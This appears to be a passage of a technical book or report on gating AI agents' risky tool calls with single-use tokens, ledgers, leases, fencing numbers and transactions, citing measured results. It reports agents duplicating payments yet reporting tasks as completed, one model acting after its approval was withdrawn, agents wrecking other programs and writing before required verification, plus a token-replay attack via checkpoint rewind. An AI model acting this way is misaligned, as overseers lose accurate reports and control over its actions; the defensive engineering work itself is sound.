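How much the token proves then depends on what the tool inspects. A backup tool that only confirms that a file exists is like a lock that follows the switch handle, since the file could be empty or damaged. Restoring the backup and comparing it with the original is closer to putting a voltage tester on the conductor. Even that test can be faulty, since a script that mistakenly compared the original table with itself would pass every time. A database team can check the test, as electricians check their testers, by giving it a deliberately damaged backup and confirming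 that the tool issues no token.

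## Using a token once, and only once

Carrying a key to a gate leaves the lock it came from empty, but an agent that sends a token to a tool still has the token. There may be more copies in its logs, a saved session or a message to another agent, and nobody can prove that all of them are gone. *One-Time Programs*, a cryptography paper by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, points out that software alone cannot limit a program to one use, because anyone can copy the program and run the copy.

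Whoever accepts the token therefore has to enforce single use. In the scheme for deleting `orders_2019`, the gate does this by changing the token's entry in the ledger from "unused" to "used". The number of copies then doesn't matter, because they all refer to the same entry.

### Two requests at once

The gate has to make that change in one step. Suppose it reads the entry first and writes to it afterwards. If two copies of a token arrive together, both can pass:

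| Moment | Request A | Request B | Ledger entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gate reads the entry | | Unused |
| 2 | | Gate reads the entry | Unused |
| 3 | Gate writes "used" and runs the tool | | Used |
| 4 | | Gate writes "used" and runs the tool | Used |

*RACEDB*, by Chen, Kwon and Lee, describes this bug in CE Phoenix Cart, an open-source program for online shops. The program counts how often customers have used a coupon, compares the count with the coupon's limit, checks the expiry date and the minimum order, and only then records the new use. A customer who logs in to two accounts in two browsers and confirms both orders at the same moment can use a single-use coupon twice, because the program checks both orders before it records either use. The paper reports 39 races between simultaneous requests, 18 of them previously unknown, in 14 web applications.

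The remedy is to put the check and the change into a single command:

```
UPDATE ledger SET status = 'used'
WHERE id = '...' AND status = 'unused'
```

The database locks the entry while it carries out the command, so the other request has to wait, and when its turn comes there is no unused entry left to change. Programmers call such a command atomic, because no other request can act on a half-finished version of it. The database reports how many entries each command changed. The gate runs the tool if that number is one and refuses the call if it is zero.

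Deleting `orders_2019` requires two tokens, so the gate should mark both as used in one transaction, a group of changes that the database makes together or not at all. Otherwise, a call with a valid pause token and an invalid restore token would use up the pause token without deleting anything.

### When the record goes back in time

Many agent programs save checkpoints so the agent can resume from an earlier point after a crash. The restored agent gets back everything it held at that point, including tokens it has since used, and its restored history doesn't show that it used them.

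*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a dishonest employee could exploit this. The employee asks an agent to delete the data of a customer, Alice, and a manager approves with a single-use token. After the deletion, the employee rewinds the agent to just after the approval and tells it to delete Bob's data instead. In two trials, the researchers reused a token on a simulated service that checked only its signature, and the service accepted it both times. A service that also kept a list of used tokens refused it. Two trials are very few, but the result was predictable because using a token doesn't change its signature. If the token had named Alice, the gate could have refused to delete Bob's data, but naming a person would not prevent a second payment to that same person.

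Restoring the ledger from a backup can also bring back used tokens. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report about HashiCorp Vault, a program that stores passwords and other secrets. Somebody used a single-use token to take a snapshot of Vault's database, and the token reappeared when they restored the snapshot, presumably because the snapshot dated from before Vault had removed it. The deletion job's ledger must therefore not be in a database that the job can restore. If operators have to restore the ledger from a backup, they should cancel every token it lists as unused, because agents may have used some of them since the backup.

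### A second token for the same permission

An agent can repeat an action even if no token ever passes the gate twice. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who confirms one transfer of $500. The issuer creates a token, the agent uses it and the bank moves the money, but the bank's reply gets lost. The agent doesn't know the transfer went through, so it asks for permission again. The issuer creates a new token, and the bank transfers another $500. Xu and colleagues call this semantic replay, because the agent used each token only once but reused the user's permission.

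A physical lock has no second key to release once its key is out, but a token issuer can produce any number of tokens on request unless it keeps a record of what it has already issued and why.

Xu and colleagues measured how often agents ask again. They tested 282 high-risk actions under four kinds of uncertain outcome, with three model families, and ran each combination three times. The agent made an equivalent request again in 4,036 of the 10,152 runs (39.8%).

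| What the agent ran into | Runs with an equivalent repeat request |
|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 58% |
| Timeout | 46% |
| Ambiguous result | 31% |
| Delegation to another agent, or a restart | 24% |

The rate of actual duplicates can be much lower. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) reports 25,930 tests of nine recent models, using simulated services for jobs such as billing, email and software deployment. When an acknowledgement was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in only 0.5% of runs, and two weaker ones in 18%. Li counted repeated actions, whereas Xu and colleagues counted repeated requests. Li's agents were also told to do everything exactly once, and most could look up whether the earlier attempt had worked. Without that instruction, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on the faults that a lookup could resolve. A good model in a good setting therefore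 seldom makes the mistake in the $500 example, but an issuer can't ensure that it is dealing with one.

### How CapLease counts permissions

CapLease, the system that Xu and colleagues built, keeps a record of each permission, separate from any token. An authorization has three parts:

- the action, made up of the user, the operation, its complete arguments and the resource it affects
- the confirmation, meaning the particular occasion on which the user agreed
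- the budget, the number of times the user allowed the action.

This list leaves out the token's own number, the agent and the session. The agent and session limit who may use an authorization and where, but a request from a different agent does not create a new authorization. The list includes the confirmation because a user may intend to send Bob $500 twice. In that case they confirm twice, and the ledger holds two authorizations. If the confirmation prompt itself needs a retry, the system has to keep the same confirmation number, or it would count one decision as two.

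Each permitted use is a slot in the ledger, and it goes through three steps:

1. Issue. The issuer checks that the confirmation covers the action and looks for an existing record of that action and confirmation together. If it finds one, it returns that record. Otherwise it creates one and gives the agent a signed copy, which the paper calls a manifest.
2. Prepare. Before the tool runs, the ledger changes the slot from "issued" to "prepared" in one atomic step, so only one of several simultaneous attempts can succeed. The slot also gets a fixed key, computed from the record's number, the slot's number and the name of the tool.
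3. Commit. The program that makes the call sends the key along with it. The tool returns a receipt with the same key, and the ledger marks the slot "committed".

In the $500 example, the lost reply leaves the slot at "prepared". When the agent asks again, the issuer finds the existing record and creates nothing new. The program repeats the call with the same key. The bank has already processed that key, so it returns the original result and moves no more money.

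A gate with only "unused" and "used" states cannot handle this case well. If it marks the token used after the call, a crash in between leaves a valid token for a transfer that has already happened. If it marks the token used before the call, a crash may mean the token is used up without the transfer happening. The "prepared" state records that the outcome is uncertain, and the fixed key makes it safe to retry the call.

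For an authorization with a budget of *b*, CapLease aims to guarantee that

effects ≤ admissions ≤ slots issued ≤ *b*

The number of slots cannot exceed the budget, because there is only one record for each action and confirmation. Admissions (the times the ledger lets a call go ahead) cannot exceed the slots, because each slot becomes "prepared" only once. Both bounds depend on the ledger alone. The bound on effects in the outside world also requires a bank that ignores repeats.

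### Receiving systems that ignore repeats

An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a customer's address is idempotent, but charging a card is not. A service can make a charge idempotent by storing the identifier, called an idempotency key, that comes with each request. If the same key arrives again, the service returns the first result without charging again.

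Li proves that checking before a retry cannot replace this unless there is a known limit on how long a request can stay in transit. Suppose a request times out. The network may have dropped it, or it may still be on its way and take effect in an hour. During that hour, the sender sees no reply and no transfer on the account in either case. A sender that always finishes the job must eventually resend a dropped request, say after ten minutes. Because it cannot tell the two cases apart, it will also resend a request that is still on its way, and the money will move twice. Waiting two hours would prevent this duplicate, but another request might take three hours to arrive.

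In Li's tests, the strongest models duplicated the action in 56% of runs in which the original request was still in transit, and in 74% of runs in which the network delivered one request twice, a fault that produces no error for the agent to notice. Li also tried making the software wait before checking. With delays of 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour gave the right result in 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 minutes. When every service accepted idempotency keys and the software attached them automatically, 94% of runs gave the right result, in an average of a minute and a half.

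Being able to check whether an action had gone through sometimes led to more duplicates. Among the strongest models, the duplicate rate was 13% for actions the agent could not look up and about 30% for non-idempotent actions it could look up. Agents that could not check usually asked a human, while those that could check trusted a lookup that did not yet show the first attempt. In 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, so an auditor should check the ledger for repeats instead of relying on the agent's account.

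The key also has to stay the same from one attempt to the next, and models do not reliably reuse it. Li found no duplicates among 432 resent requests that carried the original key. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had left the key off the first attempt or changed it for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the end. When Zheng and colleagues restored an agent from a checkpoint, it repeated a bank transfer under a new reference number in all ten trials, and the simulated bank accepted it as a new payment. A dishonest payee who could crash the agent after each payment could collect several times.

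*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes software that computes the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and the time period it falls in, so the model doesn't choose the key. This is an improvement, but a retry in the next period gets a different key, and two separate payments of the same amount to the same person within one period get the same key. In CapLease the key belongs to a slot in the ledger, so neither problem arises.

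Real services also delete keys after a while. According to *Idempotent requests*, version 1 of the interface of Stripe, a payment company, may remove a key once it is at least 24 hours old, and reusing the key then starts a new request. In *Advanced error handling*, Stripe therefore tells customers to stop retrying after 24 hours and find out what happened by other means. Adyen, another payment company, keeps keys for at least seven days but does not compare them between regions, so two regional endpoints could each accept the same payment. A CapLease slot that stays at "prepared" over a weekend is therefore no longer safe to retry with some banks, and the software should pass it to a person.

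### CapLease against other designs

Xu and colleagues compared CapLease with other designs on 282 test workflows. Each workflow contained an action that the user had not authorized, a change to the arguments after approval, a request for a second token, and an attempt to use the same token twice. Three of the other designs (Progent, PACT and AIRGuard) are published systems that check whether an agent should have permission for an action. The table gives the share of workflows in which each failure got through.

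| Design | Unauthorized action | Changed arguments | Second token for one permission | Same token used twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Progent, PACT and AIRGuard | 1.1% to 11% | 2.5% to 17% | 100% | 100% |
| SUDP | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| CapLease without a permission check | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CapLease with a permission check | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Server Ledger | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

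*SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to CapLease in its aims. It keeps the user's passwords in a separate program, the custodian, which does the job of the credential wallet in the last section. The agent proposes one exact operation, and the user reviews it on their own device and signs it. The signature also covers a random number that the custodian has just issued and will accept only once, even if a later check fails. The operation includes a limit on how many times the custodian may carry it out, from one to unlimited.

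In the comparison, SUDP refused every attempt to use the same grant twice, but each repeated request received a fresh grant under the same confirmation. That result seems a little harsh on SUDP. In the protocol that Yu and colleagues describe, each grant needs a new signature, so the user would see a second prompt for $500. They might refuse it, or they might approve it if nothing told them that the first transfer had gone through. SUDP also lets a program approve requests, and a program that signed every request matching an earlier confirmation would fail as SUDP did in the test.

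Nearly every other figure in the table is 0% or 100%, because the researchers built the workflows to trigger these failures, and each design either keeps the record that prevents a second token or does not. The results confirm that the mechanism works, but they don't show how often the failure happens in practice.

The crash tests are more demanding. Xu and colleagues killed and restarted the software in 12,000 tests that covered twelve points in the process. No used authorization became valid again, and the ledger never admitted more calls than the budget allowed. No effect happened twice when the receiving system ignored repeats, but some did with a system that accepted them, because the software had crashed after the effect and before the receipt arrived.

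CapLease also has to recognize when two requests are the same. "$500 to Bob" and "500.00 dollars to account 4471" may be the same payment. The researchers wrote rules for each tool and tested them on 324 pairs of equivalent calls. The rules reduced the number of unrecognized pairs from 45 (13.9%) to three (0.9%). In another 324 pairs, where the calls were different, the rules never treated them as the same.

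The whole system depends on correct descriptions of the tools. When these were correct, none of 9,584 security test cases ended in an unsafe action. When the researchers marked tools that change things as read-only, 9,302 cases (97%) ended in one. When they labelled outside material as coming from the user, 94% did. Signing the descriptions does not help, because a signature shows who wrote a description, not whether it is true.

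### The ledger without the token

Server Ledger, the last row of the table, has the same records and the same Issue, Prepare and Commit steps as CapLease, but the calling program gets a reference to the record instead of a manifest with the terms of the permission, and it has to ask the server to check each operation. In the comparison and in the transactional tests, Server Ledger prevented exactly what CapLease prevented. Xu and colleagues conclude that the protection comes from durable state, the lasting record of what each user approved and how much of it is left, and not from the form of the token.

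A worker's metal key is itself the guarantee, while an agent's token only refers to an entry in a ledger. If that entry is missing or wrong, even a perfectly made token is useless. Software can still provide the count guarantee, but it has to come from the ledger, and every gate has to be able to reach the ledger. The added delay is small, as CapLease's three steps take 0.92 milliseconds on average.

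The manifest still has some use when separate programs propose, approve and carry out an action, because each can read the terms of the permission directly.

### Tokens that cannot be copied

Hardware can come closer to a metal key. Goldwasser and colleagues propose a small memory device that stores two secrets and a single bit set to 0. When asked for one of the secrets, the device checks that the bit is 0, changes it to 1 and gives out the secret. Any later request gets an error. Because the device keeps its own record of use, it works without a network, provided nobody can tamper with the bit.

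*CAPSTONE* (Yu, Watt and colleagues, 2023) describes a processor design that can prevent copying. Programs reach memory only through capabilities, which the processor protects with hidden tags so that no program can forge them. An earlier design, CHERI, also has capabilities, but programs can copy them freely. Capstone adds linear capabilities, which a program can move but not copy. When a program moves one, the processor sets the original to zero, much as taking a key out leaves the lock empty. Whoever holds a linear capability can therefore be sure that nobody else has access to the same memory.

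Capstone also lets the holder of a linear capability cancel it after passing it on, which no metal key allows. Before the transfer, the holder can create a second capability that gives no access to the memory but can revoke the first at any time, wherever it has gone. The researchers ran the design in a software emulator and estimated from a simulation that programs would run up to 50% slower.

To use this protection for an AI agent, the software around the model would have to hold the capability and give the model only a name for it. But the protection works only within one machine, and most of the tools an agent calls are on other computers. Moving a token across a network means sending a copy and then erasing the original. As with the $500 transfer, if no acknowledgement comes back, the sender can erase its copy and perhaps destroy the only one, or keep it and perhaps leave two.

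## Keeping the safe state true while the token is out

A free key keeps the isolator open because the bolt stays in place until the key comes back. A token shows only that something was true when a tool issued it. Here is the job of deleting `orders_2019` again, this time with a clock:

| Time | Event | Are writes paused? |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The pause tool pauses writes and issues the pause token | Yes |
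| 14:01 | The backup finishes | Yes |
| 14:02 | The restore test passes, and the agent gets the restore token | Yes |
| 14:03 | A maintenance script finds a table that refuses writes and turns them back on | No |
| 14:04 | A clerk records a refund on an old order | No |
| 14:05 | The agent presents both tokens, and the gate deletes the table | No |

The refund is lost because it reached the table after the backup. Both tokens were genuine, unused and from the same pause, so they passed the gate's checks. With a trapped key, nobody could have moved the handle at 14:03.

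Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for it in AgentDojo, the benchmark that Suresh and Gao used for AgentCap. Of 66 tasks that need at least two tool calls, they judged by hand that 56 contain a check that some other change could overturn before the agent acts on it. The 56 are tasks where this could happen, whether or not it did. In one of their test environments, the time between check and action averaged 1.7 seconds, but an hour-long restore test would make it far longer.

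### Holding the table

One repair is to copy the bolt:

1. The pause tool turns writes off and records in the database that pause number 33 is in force.
2. From then on, the database lets only a resume tool turn writes back on.
3. The resume tool works only when somebody returns the pause token.
4. At 14:03 the script's command fails. At 14:04 the clerk gets an error message, and at 14:05 the agent deletes a table that still matches its backup.

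Step 2 is the hard one, because any program with the administrator's password can turn writes on without the resume tool.

The interfering process may well be another agent. *LeaseGuard* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses 60 scenarios in which a new task conflicts with a healthy program already using a file, a lock, a network port or a share of the machine's capacity. Without protection, two small models wrecked the existing program in 83% and 92% of cases. Telling the models to preserve it lowered the average only to 73%. A lock that made requests take turns changed nothing, because each agent waited its turn and then did the same damage.

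LeaseGuard records who holds each resource and refuses destructive requests from anybody else. With it, no existing program was lost, and the agents still finished 92% of their own tasks, mostly by taking an alternative that the software offered. The models were far smaller than the ones companies use as agents, so the 83% and 92% are weak evidence about current systems. The result that no program was lost should carry over better, because it comes from the software around the model.

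Nobody can write to the table while the token is out. This hardly matters for orders from 2019, but if the table held today's orders, the shop would have to close. If the agent crashes while holding the token, writes stay blocked forever.

### Rechecking the state

A gate can instead allow changes to the table, but refuse the deletion if the table has changed. The token then needs to include a fingerprint of the table state it was based on.

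*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) describes a system whose tokens record the state they depend on. It treats each risky action somewhat like an insured event. In the quote stage, the software puts the agent's request into a standard form and estimates a cautious price for the loss it could cause. In the bind stage, it sets that amount aside from a fixed budget and issues a token. In the commit stage, a separate program carries out the action, but only if the token still matches the facts. The token's `world_readset_hash` field is a fingerprint of the state on which the quote relied. If that state has changed, the software must produce a new quote or fall back on a safer action.

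The fingerprint is the output of a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string that differs if the data differ. Two tables with the same contents can list their rows in different orders, so Chen first puts the data in a standard form. The software sorts tables, rows and columns, rounds decimal numbers to a millionth, and writes times in UTC to the millisecond. It then applies SHA-256, a standard hash function.

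For `orders_2019`, the backup tool would fingerprint the data it copied, and the restore test would include that fingerprint in its token. At 14:05 the delete gate would fingerprint the table again, get a different result because of the refund, and block the deletion. The agent would have to take another backup, but the clerk could keep working.

Rechecking takes time because the gate has to read every row again. A busy table may also change so often that no backup is ever current. Comparing revision numbers, which go up by one with each change, is much quicker. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes*, tested revision numbers on 300 approved changes that had waited in a queue. In 160 cases, something else had changed the target since the approval. Software that checked only the approval overwrote the newer version in all 160. Software that also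 compared revisions refused those 160 and applied the 140 approvals that were still current.

The designer also has to choose what the fingerprint covers. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) found that counters covering a whole service blocked nine harmless actions after something unrelated had changed, while checks limited to the facts behind each action allowed all nine. But if the fingerprint leaves out a table that matters, the gate will miss changes to that table.

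Even a well-chosen recheck goes stale if the state changes between the check and the action. A failure of this kind took down part of Amazon's cloud, AWS, in October 2025. According to AWS, several copies of one program were updating the internet addresses of its services, and each copy checked only once, before it started, that its plan was newer than the last one applied. One copy then ran unusually slowly. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* explains that a newer plan was in place by the time the slow copy wrote its addresses, so it put an old plan back. Another copy deleted the old plan, as it was designed to, and left a major database service with no address.

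### Checking and acting in one transaction

The remaining gap closes if nothing can happen between the check and the action. A database can do this with a transaction:

```
BEGIN
    lock orders_2019 so that nobody else can write to it
    compare its fingerprint with the one in the restore token
    if they differ, cancel the transaction and refuse the call
    delete orders_2019
COMMIT
```

If the clerk's refund arrives before the lock, the fingerprints differ. If it arrives after the lock, it waits and then fails because the table no longer exists. The lock holds the safe state in place as the bolt does, but only until the transaction ends.

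Santos-Grueiro compared the options on three small test systems. Each had four cases where the action should go ahead and four where it should not. Without any check, all 12 forbidden actions went through. A recheck just before the action stopped three of them, and failed whenever the change came after the recheck. A check inside the same operation as the action stopped all 12. No method blocked any of the 12 permitted actions.

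Combining two calls into one tool makes a collision less likely but doesn't prevent it by itself. When Lilienthal and Hong fused pairs of tool calls, removing the model's reasoning step between them, the gap between the calls shrank from 1.7 seconds to 0.07. Another program can still get in during that gap unless the service holds a lock.

A transaction also makes writers wait while the gate reads the table, though with a revision number the wait is very short. Some databases do not allow this transaction. PostgreSQL can delete a table inside one and undo the deletion if a later step fails, but MySQL makes the deletion final at once. An email or a bank transfer cannot go into a database transaction.

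If the job can restore a database, the ledger should be in a different one. Somebody might then cancel the agent's permission in the ledger after the gate has read it but before the action happens. Santos-Grueiro limits this risk with a reservation, a second single-use token that the approval service issues for one exact action. The service that performs the action uses up the reservation in the same transaction. Cancelling the permission does not cancel a reservation already issued, but the reservation expires quickly. If it lasts one second and both services' clocks are within a millisecond of the true time, the action can happen no more than 1.002 seconds after the reservation is issued.

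Very short reservations fail instead because they expire before workers can use them. In one test, 16 workers shared a single program, and the typical delay between getting a reservation and using it was 342 milliseconds. With a limit of 100 milliseconds, almost nothing finished, but more than 95% did when each worker had its own program.

### Keys do not expire, but leases do

Keys and tokens differ most in what happens when the holder disappears. A trapped key never expires, so the plant stays off if someone loses the key. Software designers usually prefer a lease, a right to hold a resource for a set time, so that one crashed program cannot stop everything else.

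*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) introduced the idea for computers that keep local copies of files from a shared server. Suppose a workstation fetches a program with a 10-second lease. Until the lease runs out, the workstation can reuse its copy without asking the server, because the server won't change the original without the approval of every leaseholder. After that, it has to ask again. If a workstation crashes and can't approve a new version, the server waits for its lease to run out, which delays the installation by at most 10 seconds.

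In these terms, a trapped key is a lease that never expires. Gray and Cheriton calculated that a file server would gain very little from endless leases. With 10-second leases, its total traffic was only 4.5% higher than with endless ones.

The holder of a lease has to stop using it in time, so the holder needs an accurate clock. The holder has to count from when the server granted the lease, not from when the message arrived, and leave a margin for clock error. If the message takes 0.1 seconds to arrive and process, and the clocks may disagree by 0.5 seconds, the holder can safely use a 10-second lease for 9.4 seconds. A slow clock is dangerous because the holder keeps using the lease after it has expired on the server, while a fast clock only causes extra requests.

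A program cannot check its clock while it is frozen. Kleppmann (2016), in *How to do distributed locking*, lists ordinary reasons for a program to stop for seconds or minutes, such as clearing unused memory or waiting for a slow disk. When it resumes, it carries on as if no time had passed. Checking the lease just before writing doesn't help, because the program may freeze between the check and the write. The network can also delay the request itself, as in an incident at GitHub where it held messages up for about 90 seconds.

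### Fencing numbers

Kleppmann's remedy is a number that goes up each time somebody gets the lease. The holder sends it with every request, and the storage service refuses any request whose number is lower than one it has already seen. Such numbers are usually called fencing tokens, but "fencing number" avoids confusion with the tokens in this scheme. Suppose the pause on `orders_2019` is a 10-minute lease:

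| Time | Event | Current number |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Agent A pauses writes and gets lease 33 | 33 |
| 14:02 | The restore test passes, and A's computer freezes | 33 |
| 14:10 | The lease lapses, and writes resume | 34 |
| 14:12 | Agent B pauses writes for another job and gets lease 35 | 35 |
| 14:15 | A wakes and asks to delete the table, with number 33 | 35 |

The gate refuses A's request because 33 is not the current number. In Kleppmann's example the number rises only when a new holder gets the lease, but in the table it also rises at 14:10. Without that change, if A had woken at 14:11, before B arrived, the highest number would still have been 33, and the gate would have deleted a table that people had been writing to for a minute. The number therefore has to rise when the pause ends as well as when the next one begins. The gate also has to compare the numbers in the same transaction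 as the deletion, or the check can be out of date by the time the deletion runs.

B cannot assume that A did nothing before A's lease expired. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) uses similar numbers and warns that a new number is not evidence that an earlier action didn't happen. If A had sent a payment at 14:09, the lease's expiry at 14:10 would not have reversed the payment.

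Fencing works on A because everything A can do to the table has to go through a gate. It cannot protect a fitter inside a machine, because the machine would start if the isolation lapsed after 10 minutes. A lease therefore suits a pause only when a gate can turn away everyone who relies on the pause. If an agent shuts down a pump so that a technician can open it, the shutdown must last until the technician ends it, however long production has to wait.

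Some software work is also hard to fence. A backup tool still reading the table at 14:10 will end up with a mixture of old and new rows, and it sends no request that the gate could refuse. When it finishes, it can check whether the pause number has changed since it started, and issue no token if it has.

No time limit removes the problem. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, LeaseGuard could reclaim a resource from a program that had crashed, but it also let an agent destroy a healthy program that had failed to renew its lease. It had only the elapsed time to go by, and a silent program may be dead or just slow. Zhang and colleagues point out that, for approvals, a short limit rejects a careful reviewer and a long one still leaves time for somebody to edit the file. Surapani and colleagues note that if permissions run out in the middle of a job, people get tired of renewing them and start granting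 broad ones that the software remembers.

### When an agent crashes with the token

An agent that crashes while writes are on hold is like a worker who has gone missing with a key. The worker may have driven home with it, or may be lying injured behind the machine. The exchange box stays locked in both cases, and somebody has to find out which happened.

In lockout/tagout, a related practice, each worker puts a personal padlock on the isolator. According to *Release from Lockout/Tagout*, guidance from the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, the worker who applied the lock must remove it. If that worker is unavailable, the employer may have it removed under a procedure prepared in advance. According to a letter to the regulator, reproduced by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, the employer must at least confirm that the worker is not on site, make all reasonable efforts to reach them,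 and make sure they know about the removal when they return to work.

A similar procedure for an agent would be:

1. Stop the agent's program, so that it cannot wake up later.
2. Find out what happened to any call that the ledger lists as "prepared".
3. Cancel the agent's unused tokens in the ledger.
4. Raise the pause number and turn writes back on, in one transaction.

Step 3 must come before step 4, or for a moment writes would be on while the deletion tokens still worked. Cancelling a token's ledger entry disables every copy at once, whereas a lost physical key can turn up a month later and still fit its lock. Step 4 gives a second defence. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a number of this kind that rises when, for example, somebody withdraws an approval or the target changes, so that older authorizations fail when an agent tries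 to use them.

The agent that wants the table next should not decide whether to revoke the current holder's access. LeaseGuard allows an override only with a single-use token that names the requester, the operation and the resource. An early version identified a resource's holder by task name alone, so another agent could displace the holder by giving that name. The later version also checks an authenticated identity.

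Telling the agent that it no longer has permission helps, but the gate still has to enforce the change. Santos-Grueiro had owners withdraw approval or change some other condition during 36 test runs per model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went ahead without authority in 25 runs when it received no notice and in one run when it did. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, improved only from 26 runs to 15, mostly because it had already sent the request before a notice could arrive.

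### Returning tokens

An exchange box releases the isolator keys only when every door key is back, but a used token does not come back. The resume tool can check the ledger instead. It lifts pause 33 only when the ledger shows that every token descended from that pause has been used, returned or cancelled. If the agent gives up after the restore test, it hands back the restore token and the ledger records it as cancelled. The pause token can end the pause only after that.

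Returning a token is a weaker guarantee than returning a door key. The key cannot leave its lock until the door is shut, but an agent can return a token while a copying job it started is still running. The resume tool therefore needs to check the database for any such job, rather than treat the token as proof that none remains.

Software can sometimes undo unfinished work automatically. *Token Coherence* (2026) proposes a scheme for agents that edit shared documents. If the agent with the right to edit doesn't deliver its changes in time, the system releases the document and restores the last finished version, and other agents fetch it again. This is safe because no other agent had seen the unfinished edits.

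Deletion cannot be reversed in this way. A trapped-key sequence can run in reverse because an open isolator can be closed and an unlocked door can be locked. The work done behind the door may be irreversible, such as cutting a cable, but it is not a step in the sequence. In the database job, the last step, deleting the table, is itself irreversible. Returning the pause token does not bring the table back. The backup can recreate it, but any report or program that needed the table in the meantime will already have failed.

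Chen's system treats changing a row as reversible if the old value can be recovered, and deleting a table as irreversible. When the budget doesn't cover a deletion, the software logs the proposal and leaves the table alone. A larger budget can permit the deletion but doesn't make it any easier to undo. In a replay of 360 recorded runs on database tasks, budgets of up to 6,250 units allowed no destructive actions, while a budget of 6,500 allowed a destructive action in 53% of the runs.

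A designer can also add a reverse step where none exists. The agent's tool could rename `orders_2019` and block access to it, and a separate program could delete it after 30 days. Anyone who needed the table during that month could ask to have it restored. The company pays for another month of storage, and the final deletion still needs a fresh check that the backup works.

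## What happens when agents meet an enforced order

An interlock for agents is worth building only if agents take steps out of the stated order often enough to matter, and if they can still finish their work when a gate blocks a call. Researchers have measured both, mostly on models that have since been surpassed.

### How often agents break an order

*CCTU* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 200 tasks. The tasks had an average of seven kinds of rule each, such as a limit on tool calls, a format for the answer or a set order for calling tools. Every model broke at least one rule in more than half the tasks, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in 87%.

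Those figures are weak evidence about order alone, because they cover 12 kinds of rule, and the models most often broke the limits on calls and the requirements for the final answer. Only half of the tasks had steps that built on one another, so only those could include a rule about order. Software rejected each call that came too early and replied with the tools that had to come first, so the benchmark counts attempts to break the order. After feedback of this sort, Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65% of its mistakes of all kinds, every other model corrected fewer than 60%, and OpenAI's o3 corrected only 19%.

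*Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner measure. It tested five models on 97 customer-service tasks at a simulated bank. The agent had to verify the customer's identity before any write (a call that changes the bank's records). In the basic version, no code enforced this order. The table shows how often the agent made at least one write before verifying the customer.

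| Model | Tasks with an early write, documents supplied | Tasks with an early write, agent searches for documents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.7% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 10.4% | 14.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4.3% | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4.3% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3.1% | 1.0% |

The lower rates in the last column do not necessarily mean that the agents were more careful. Many of the write tools appear only in the bank's documents, so an agent that fails to find the right document cannot make the write. An agent that makes few writes also has few chances to break the order. Three small open models made only about a tenth as many writes as the others, and one of them, Gemma-4, spent a whole task looking up the same customer's name 27 times.

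The rate also depends on which model plays the customer. Qwen3.5-Flash wrote too early in 32.0% of tasks when GPT-4o mini played the customer and in 10.4% when DeepSeek-V4-Pro did. Lim and colleagues explain that the weaker simulated customer does less to advance the identity check, so more conversations reach a write without one. Rates from studies with different simulated customers are therefore not comparable.

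Better written instructions helped in the worst case. With three files describing the bank's procedures added to the prompt, Haiku's rate of early writes fell from 41.7% to 15.6%, but the share of tasks it completed also fell, from 25.0% to 15.6%.

### A gate on the tool

Lim and colleagues also tried two ways of enforcing the order with code.

The first version divides the conversation into phases, such as greeting, verification, planning and execution, and gives the model only the tools and instructions for the current phase. Before execution begins, the code checks whether the agent has verified the customer, and sends the agent back if not.

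The other version leaves the agent with all its tools, but software intercepts any write attempted before a successful verification and returns a request to verify. The table compares both versions with the basic agent, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro with the documents supplied.

| Version | Tasks run | Tasks with an early write | Tasks completed | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 93 | 4.3% | 46.2% | $0.009 |
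| Phases | 90 | 4.4% | 20.0% | $0.016 |
| Gate on the write tools | 96 | 0% | 49.0% | $0.022 |

The phases failed because nothing at the write tool checked for verification. The code inferred the current phase from the conversation and sometimes got it wrong. If it mistook a write for advice, the write went through. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash searched for its own documents, the phases raised early writes from 2.1% of tasks to 9.5%. Restricting the tools also interfered with legitimate work, and the phase version completed significantly fewer tasks on four of the five models when the documents were supplied.

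A trapped-key system has its lock on the door, so it works regardless of what stage people believe the job has reached. The same is true of the gate on the write tools.

None of the 467 writes that the gate let through came before verification. This mainly confirms that the code works, since the gate refuses every such write by design. The 4.3% for the basic agent is a share of tasks. Counted by call, 1.4% of its writes came too early, which would be six or seven in 467. The more informative result is that the agent could still do its job, completing 47 of 96 tasks with the gate and 43 of 93 without it. That difference is well within the noise, because the researchers ran each version once and a repeat of similar runs differed by up to about three tasks.

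This was a fairly easy test, however, because the researchers tried the gate only on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which seldom broke the rule in the first place. Haiku would have run into the gate in perhaps two tasks out of five. The researchers attribute the increase in cost to longer conversations when the agent has to go back and verify, but something else probably contributed. That happened in only about four tasks, and each would have had to cost more than 30 times the usual amount to account for the whole increase.

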